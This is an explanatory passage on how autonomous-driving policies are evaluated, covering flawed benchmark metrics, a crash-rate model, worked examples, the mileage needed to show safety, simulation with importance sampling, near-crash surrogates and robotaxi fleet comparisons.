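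Bench2Drive's separate comfort score is more obviously flawed because it rewards standing still. The score is the share of one-second segments in a drive that count as comfortable. Stationary segments always pass, and errors in units and sampling rates made nearly all actual driving fail. Across eight policies, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the errors and scored comfort by distance instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06. The driving score doesn't include comfort, so this flaw doesn't affect the comparison with NAVSIM.

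Even a sound closed-loop test yields several scores, and they don't correlate perfectly. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiment, the distance driven between infractions had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of trips completed, but only 0.44 with average progress towards the destination. An offline score that predicts how far a policy gets may therefore predict poorly how often it breaks the rules or hits something.

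### One name, several formulas on nuScenes

Papers can also compute offline scores differently under the same name. nuScenes, a dataset of real driving recordings, was long the usual test for displacement error and collisions. Dauner and colleagues report that it has no standard scoring method for policies that drive from sensor data. Papers differ in how they average errors over time, which objects and moments they leave out, and how fine a grid they use to check for collisions.

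Correlations between published nuScenes scores and driving results may reflect differences in how papers calculate the scores as well as differences between policies. If a plan's error at half-second intervals is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 metres, one paper could report the three-second error as 1.2 metres, the final value, while another could report 0.57 metres, the average up to that point. The same plan would look about twice as accurate in the second paper. A coarse collision grid can also record a crash between two cars that pass 30 centimetres apart, because both occupy part of the same cell.

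### No comparable study of accident detection

All these studies score a policy's plans, its actions or its answers to questions. No published study appears to correlate detection rates with the number of closed-loop crashes across a set of accident monitors. NAVSIM's collision and time-to-collision parts check whether the policy's plan is dangerous, not whether anything raised a warning.

The closest evidence is the earlier comparison of two traffic predictors, in which better warnings did not clearly lead to fewer crashes. Two predictors are too few to establish a correlation in either direction. A proper study would test each of many monitors with the same policy, the same response to a flag, and the same situations. It would also have to hold the false-alarm rate constant, since a monitor that flags everything might prevent crashes by keeping the car stationary.

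## From test scores to crash risk on the road

A vehicle's crash rate depends on how often it meets danger and how often it then crashes. Suppose we sort everything a vehicle meets into kinds of situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. If the vehicle meets kind $k$ on average $\lambda_k$ times per mile, and a share $q_k$ of those encounters end in a crash of the stated severity, the crash rate is:

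$$R = \sum_k \lambda_k\,q_k$$

In each encounter the monitor either flags the danger or misses it. Let $d_k$ be the detection rate for kind $k$, $c_k$ the chance of a crash after a flag, and $m_k$ the chance of a crash after a miss. Then:

$$q_k = d_k\,c_k + (1-d_k)\,m_k$$

Accident detection rate appears here only as $d_k$, but published figures usually pool the kinds in the test set's proportions. A monitor that catches 99% of slowing cars and 50% of pedestrians stepping out would score 94% on a test with nine slowing cars for every pedestrian, and 75% on a test with equal numbers. We can't get the crash rate from either figure without also knowing how often the vehicle meets each kind on the road.

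The sum has to include ordinary driving, where needless braking or a simple mistake by the policy can cause a crash even though no danger was present. This part may be large. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* cites a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

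The formula doesn't include imitation rate. Copying a careful driver may help a policy get into fewer dangerous situations or respond to them better, but the imitation rate doesn't measure how much it helps.

### Two policies, two rankings

This example uses assumed numbers. Policy A scores higher than policy B on both metrics, but B responds much better to the dangers it flags. With either policy, 60% of missed dangers end in a crash.

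| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation rate | 98% | 93% |
| Accident detection rate | 95% | 80% |
| Flagged dangers that end in a crash | 50% | 10% |
| Missed dangers that end in a crash | 60% | 60% |
| All dangerous encounters that end in a crash | 50.5% | 20% |
| Crashes per million miles, if each meets danger 10 times | 5.05 | 2.0 |
| Crashes per million miles, if B meets danger 30 times | 5.05 | 6.0 |

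For policy A, the crash risk per encounter is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 50.5%. For policy B, it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. A developer who relied on the two metrics would choose A, but if both policies meet danger equally often, A crashes about two and a half times as often as B. A is safer per mile only if B's driving leads it into danger more than about two and a half times as often as A's does.

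The example also shows where further work would help. Perfect detection would halve B's crash risk per encounter, from 20% to 10%, but would reduce A's only from 50.5% to 50%, because A responds so badly to its flags.

A change in how a policy drives can even raise its detection rate while making it more dangerous. Suppose B meets ten dangers per million miles and flags eight of them. A new version follows other cars too closely, so it meets 20 more dangers over the same distance and flags all of them. Its detection rate on its own drives rises from 80% to 93% (28 out of 30), but its crashes double from 2 to 4 per million miles.

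Popov, Strigini and colleagues built a more detailed model of this kind in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025). Their simulated car switches between fast and slow driving, both on junctions and between them, and occasionally meets a hazard that requires braking. It detects the hazard promptly, late or not at all, and then either crashes or avoids a crash. They took the timing of hazards from recordings of human drivers but had to assume many of the failure rates.

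When Popov and colleagues assumed that the car overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and otherwise drove perfectly, the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. When they instead assumed perfect perception and a driving policy that failed at a rate of $10^{-5}$, apparently per hour spent braking for hazards, the chance was 1.2%. They conclude that safety depends heavily on the policy's reliability. They describe the difference between the two results as two orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 12.

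The comparison depends as much on the model's assumptions as on its structure. Any need to brake at 2 m/s² or more counts as a hazard, so the car meets more than a hundred an hour. At that frequency it would miss around a thousand in 9,100 hours, and the low accident figures imply that fewer than one missed hazard in 100,000 leads to a crash. Missed hazards can therefore hardly matter in this model, although they would matter a great deal with the 60% assumed above. Popov and colleagues also treat hazards as events that the car's behaviour doesn't cause, which rules out the difference in exposure that could reverse the ranking of A and B.

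### What a crash-free record proves

Developers can avoid estimating all these terms by counting crashes directly. The difficulty is the mileage. If a fleet's true crash rate is $r$ per mile and crashes happen independently, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

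This is the 95% upper limit on the crash rate after $n$ miles with no crashes. A fleet that has driven a million miles without a crash could still have a crash rate of three per million miles.

American roads had 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2025). If each death is treated as a separate event, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. A fleet with half the average death rate would have 1.5 expected deaths over that distance, and so only a 22% chance of having none.

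Other goals need more driving. These are rough calculations from the same death rate:

| Goal | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Show a rate below the average, with no deaths | 250 million |
| Show that a fleet that is really 20% safer is safer than average | 4.5 billion |
| Measure the fleet's death rate to within 20% | 8 billion |
| Show that a fleet that is really 2% safer is safer than average | 550 billion |

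In the rows for the 20% and 2% improvements, the fleet has only about an even chance of success. RAND, an American research organisation, made the best-known estimates of this kind in 2016. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) quotes the range as hundreds of millions of miles and, in some scenarios, hundreds of billions.

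Comparing rates of less severe crashes takes far fewer miles. Michigan had about three crashes of all severities per million miles between 2016 and 2021, so a fleet would need about a million crash-free miles to show a lower rate. If it had one crash, it would need about 1.6 million miles.

The 3/n rule assumes that the rate is constant. If the developer replaces the policy halfway through, the record covers two different policies. If the fleet later moves to busier streets, the record may be too favourable even if the policy hasn't changed.

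### Making rare crashes common in simulation

Testing in a simulator puts nobody at risk, but it also takes many runs to measure rare events. A tester who simulates ordinary traffic needs about $1/(p\varepsilon^2)$ runs to estimate an event's probability $p$ to within a relative error $\varepsilon$. For an event that happens once in a million runs, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs.

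Importance sampling reduces this number. The tester makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose other drivers jump a red light in one run out of 100,000, and the tester raises this to one in 100. Each crash that follows a jumped light then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 runs produce 50 such crashes, they count as 0.05 crashes, and the estimated rate is 0.05 / 10,000, or five per million runs.

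The correction is simple if the tester knows which behaviour to make more common. O'Kelly and colleagues used an automatic search, the cross-entropy method, to find it. The search starts from ordinary traffic, picks out the most dangerous runs, shifts the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those runs, and repeats. They used a form of imitation learning to learn the range of ordinary driving styles from video of American highway traffic. The test covered six vehicles on about two kilometres of a Californian highway.

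The search produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary sampling, so at best it would reduce the 100 million runs above to about 5 million. O'Kelly and colleagues measured danger by the lowest time-to-collision in each run and counted runs below a threshold, so their estimates include close calls as well as crashes. Calculating crash risk from these estimates still requires knowing how many of the close calls would become crashes.

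Importance sampling also can't correct a poor model of traffic. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) notes that simulations built on everyday driving data typically generate few severe crashes, so comparisons based on these simulations mostly cover minor crashes. In-depth crash records overrepresent severe crashes because investigators tend to select them.

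*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao et al., 2025) adds that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently. If 1% of driving takes place on slippery roads and 1% in poor visibility, a simulator that draws the two separately combines them in 0.01% of runs. But if the same storms cause both, the true share could be as high as 1%, a hundred times more, and running the simulator for longer would not correct the error.

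### Autoware at Mcity

The best worked example of a direct estimate is the test of Autoware.Universe at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. Autoware is an open-source driving system with separate modules for tasks such as perception and predicting other vehicles' paths. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* treated it as a black box, so a tester could apply the same method to a learned driving policy.

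The researchers began with a "driver licensing test" of 14 scenarios in simulation, each containing 33 to 84 cases. They chose the cases by how hard the vehicle would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision, and ran each case three times. The vehicle failed a case if it collided in any of the three runs, and failed a scenario if it failed any case in it.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios according to the paper's detailed results, though the introduction says 8. It passed 499 of the 723 cases, and the failures were concentrated in particular scenarios. Autoware passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crosswalk but failed 26 of 33 with a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. It also failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into Autoware's lane.

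Some of these failures came after Autoware had responded to the danger. In one, another car turned left across its path. Autoware began to brake within a second but reached a deceleration of only 3 m/s², when it needed more than 4.3. A detection rate might count this as a success, since the vehicle evidently detected the danger, but it adds to the share of detected dangers that end in a crash.

To estimate the crash rate, the researchers simulated whole laps of Mcity, with junctions, roundabouts and other traffic. They used importance sampling to make dangerous manoeuvres more common, multiplying the estimated chance of each kind of collision by 3,000, up to a cap. Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The average human rate was 0.000003 per mile, about a thousandth of Autoware's.

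Several assumptions lie behind that ratio:

- The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception module and gave it the exact positions of other road users. Errors in perception would probably raise the crash rate.
- They excluded runs in which Autoware got stuck. This could bias the result either way, since a car that stops in a roundabout may cause a crash or may simply block traffic.
- The simulated crashes include impacts at less than 5 mph, whereas the human rate comes from Michigan's crash records, which probably omit many such bumps.
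- The vehicle drove in good weather, in daylight, on streets with a 30 mph limit. The human rate comes from the state's crash data and may cover a wider mix of conditions.

None of these is likely to explain a factor of 1,000. If the human figure were ten times too low, Autoware would still crash 100 times as often as a person. But the ratio is too uncertain for finer comparisons, such as whether a much better policy is 20% safer than a person.

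The researchers used Michigan's crash data to set how often simulated drivers fail to notice things. The simulator's crash rate for human drivers was then 2.93 per million miles, close to the rate of 3.00 on Michigan's roads. The researchers present this match as confirmation that the simulator is realistic. It shows that the adjustment worked, but it isn't independent evidence that simulated drivers would behave realistically around an automated vehicle.

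Tests over whole laps also showed how Autoware created danger for itself. In roundabouts, where it had the right of way, it slowed for aggressive drivers only after they had entered its path, which led to repeated crashes. At a junction it stopped on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going. A test that starts with the danger already in place would miss this behavior. The researchers give staying out of another driver's blind spot as an example of preventing danger, since it makes a dangerous cut-in less likely.

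### Near-crashes as a substitute

Near-crashes offer more data from real roads. *Multitasking additional-to-driving* (2020) gives the definition used in SHRP 2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. A near-crash is any event in which a road user has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. Two such studies, with counts from *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) and *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024), show how much more common near-crashes are:

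| Study | Miles | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car Study | about 2 million | 68 | 760 | 11 |
| SHRP 2 | 34.5 million | about 2,000 | about 7,000 | 3.5 |

Counting more events gives a more precise rate, to within about 24% for 68 events and about 7% for 760. But the two studies' ratios of crashes to near-crashes differ so much that a developer who observed 100 near-crashes would predict 9 crashes from the first study and 29 from the second. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a crash, since SHRP 2 includes low-risk tyre strikes, such as hitting a kerb.

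The main evidence that near-crashes and crashes have similar causes comes from the 100-Car Study. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) found a strong relationship between how often contributing factors appeared in near-crashes and how often they appeared in crashes. They also found that combining the two gives more precise estimates of how much a factor raises crash risk, but that these estimates are consistently too low.

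For example, suppose distraction triples the crash rate but only doubles the near-crash rate. With 11 near-crashes for every crash in undistracted driving, the combined rate rises by a factor of (3 + 2 × 11) / 12, or about 2.1. The estimate mostly reflects near-crashes, so a researcher would correctly identify distraction as dangerous but underestimate how much it raises the crash rate.

Severity is harder to handle. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* points out that a near-crash has no impact, injury or damage to assess, and that people differ widely in how serious they think one was. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) describes an attempt to address this, in which raters scored 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2 under a fixed protocol and researchers compared them with crashes of four severity levels and with normal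 driving. The researchers concluded that near-crashes are useful for modelling high- and moderate-severity events, but left improving validity for extreme crashes to future work.

Critics doubt that the approach can work for serious crashes. In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, Ronald Knipling argues that mixed collections of "safety-critical events" are not known to resemble the crashes that injure and kill people. His main example is research on truck drivers' working hours. In *The Heterogeneity Principle*, Knipling and af Wählberg (2019) reject the assumption that minor and serious accidents share the same causes, and argue that causes also differ by crash type.

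The mix of types alone can reverse a ranking. Assume that one in 10,000 rear-end near-crashes would have caused a serious injury, and one in 200 near-crashes with a pedestrian:

| Per million miles (assumed) | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end near-crashes | 100 | 200 |
| Near-crashes with a pedestrian | 10 | 2 |
| All near-crashes | 110 | 202 |
| Expected serious injuries | 0.06 | 0.03 |

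Policy D has nearly twice as many near-crashes but causes half as many serious injuries. A tester who reported each type of near-crash separately would see why, but would still need reliable conversion rates to work out which policy was safer overall.

The critics make a good case against a single total, but a weaker one against narrower uses, such as comparing severe rear-end near-crashes before and after a change to one policy. Li, Cao and colleagues take a similar middle position on measures such as time-to-collision. They consider these reliable for ranking events by severity but not for calculating absolute crash risk, because many encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. Statistical methods can extrapolate from close calls to crashes, but they depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the rarest events.

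### Hard braking and dangerous roads

Hard braking is easier to record than a near-crash because no one has to watch a video. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared braking data from Android Auto, Google's in-car phone system, with ten years of police-reported crashes in Virginia and California. In monthly counts, 18 times as many road segments had hard braking as had a reported crash. After adjusting for features such as road type and ramps, the paper found that segments with more hard braking also had more crashes in both states.

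The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the rate of hard braking was associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but even a tiny effect can be significant in samples this large (about 65,000 road segments in Virginia and 100,000 in California).

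The researchers describe hard braking as a "reliable" stand-in for crash risk. That seems too strong for California, although hard braking may still help find extreme cases. At one freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, hard braking was more than 70 times the average for the state's freeways, and over 80 crashes had occurred in ten years.

The data also describe places, so they show little about drivers or policies. A merge with short ramps makes everyone brake hard and crash more often. A policy may brake hard because it notices hazards late, or because it stops for hazards that another policy would hit. In the *IGDrivSim* experiments, the penalty that taught policies to brake hard also reduced their collisions. To justify scoring policies by hard braking, one would have to show that policies that brake hard more often also crash more often on the same roads.

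### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Robotaxi fleets now supply crash data from public roads. In the United States, a standing order from the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, requires operators of automated driving systems to report crashes above certain severity thresholds, but not to report their mileage. Without mileage figures, readers can't tell whether 50 reported crashes came from a poor fleet that drove one million miles or a good one that drove 100 million.

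Scanlon and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, only Waymo voluntarily publishes both mileage and crash data for its fleet. Waymo has done so since late 2024, with mileage broken down into small map squares. The researchers also say that, as of December 2025, only one company had provided enough public data for a rigorous statistical analysis. They all work for Waymo, so they have an interest in the standard others use to judge its fleet, but most of their advice on method would apply equally to a competitor.

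The human crash rate used for comparison has to come from similar roads at similar times. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study by Chen and others of an automated fleet in San Francisco. During early testing, the fleet drove in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, it spent more time in dense areas, and the human crash rate for the mix of streets it drove on was over 30% above the county average.

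If, for example, human drivers had 2.0 crashes per million miles across the county and 2.6 on the fleet's streets, a fleet with 2.2 would look 10% worse than human drivers against the county figure but 15% better against the figure for its own streets. The error can also make a fleet look safer than it is, as a comparison with the county average would have done during the early testing.

The crash data for the fleet and for human drivers must also match in severity and reporting. According to Li, Cao and colleagues, police reports miss 30% to 40% of minor and no-injury crashes. If police records miss 35% of minor crashes and a fleet reports all of its own, the fleet will appear to have 54% more minor crashes than human drivers even when the true rates are equal. Researchers can limit the problem by comparing only outcomes that both sides record in the same way, such as crashes in which an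 airbag deployed. More severe outcomes are usually better recorded but rarer, so comparing them requires more miles of driving.

A less obvious mistake is to compare rates that count different things. A two-car collision is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so if human drivers have 100 such collisions in 100 million miles, their rate is one crash, or two crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet operator counts a crash whenever one of its vehicles is involved, so its rate is comparable to the human rate of two crashed vehicles per million miles. The national death rate used earlier raises the same issue, because one crash can involve several vehicles and kill several people.

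Some studies of older safety technology had no mileage data, so they instead used the number of crashes of a type they assumed the technology didn't affect. A study of automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists, for example, assumed that the system wouldn't change how often other cars hit the vehicle from behind. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that this would work for automated driving, because the system controls everything the vehicle does and could change the rate of any type of crash. In about 57 million miles of automated driving, Kusano and others found that rear-end impacts happened in notably different ways than they did with human drivers.

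Large datasets also allow selective reporting. An analyst who divides crashes by city, type, severity and time period can wait to report until some combination favours the fleet. Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the human benchmarks, the outcomes and the reporting period before analysing the fleet's results. They also call for giving independent researchers access to the data, which matters more here than usual because the companies hold most of it.

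Even a fleet with a long record may have driven too few miles to show that its death rate is below the national average. By the 3/n rule, 57 million miles without a death would leave an upper limit of 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times that average. But the same distance would produce about 170 crashes at a typical human rate of three per million miles, which is enough to detect a moderate difference in crash rate.

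### Why a low crash rate does not validate either metric

A fleet's crash rate is the total of all the terms in the formula. Because it reflects the policy, the monitor, the sensors, the streets the company chose and how other drivers react, it is the right measure of the whole system, but we can't work out the individual terms from it. Policy B, with an 80% detection rate, has two crashes per million miles if it meets danger ten times in that distance. Policy A, with a 95% detection rate, has almost the same crash rate if it meets danger four times.

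Separating crashes by type, as Scanlon and colleagues recommend, can show where a system is weak. If a fleet has unusually many crashes with cyclists, the monitor may have missed the cyclists, the policy may have braked too gently, or the vehicles may have passed too many cyclists too closely. Crash counts alone don't distinguish these explanations, so the developer would need logs that record whether the monitor flagged a danger before each crash and how many flagged dangers the vehicles avoided.

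Testing whether either metric predicts crash risk would require several fleets, or several versions of one policy, all scored on the same test and then compared on matched roads. The federal crash reports and Waymo's public downloads cover crashes and mileage but don't include a detection rate or an imitation rate for each software version. Only one company has adequate data, so there is also only one fleet to compare.

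Successive versions from the same company could provide more comparisons, but each comparison would require a lot of driving. If a new version reduced crashes from 2.0 to 1.5 per million miles, the company would have to drive each version about 54 million miles to have an even chance of detecting the drop at the usual 95% confidence level. If the new version also had better sensors or served different streets, the result still wouldn't show whether its higher detection rate had caused the drop.
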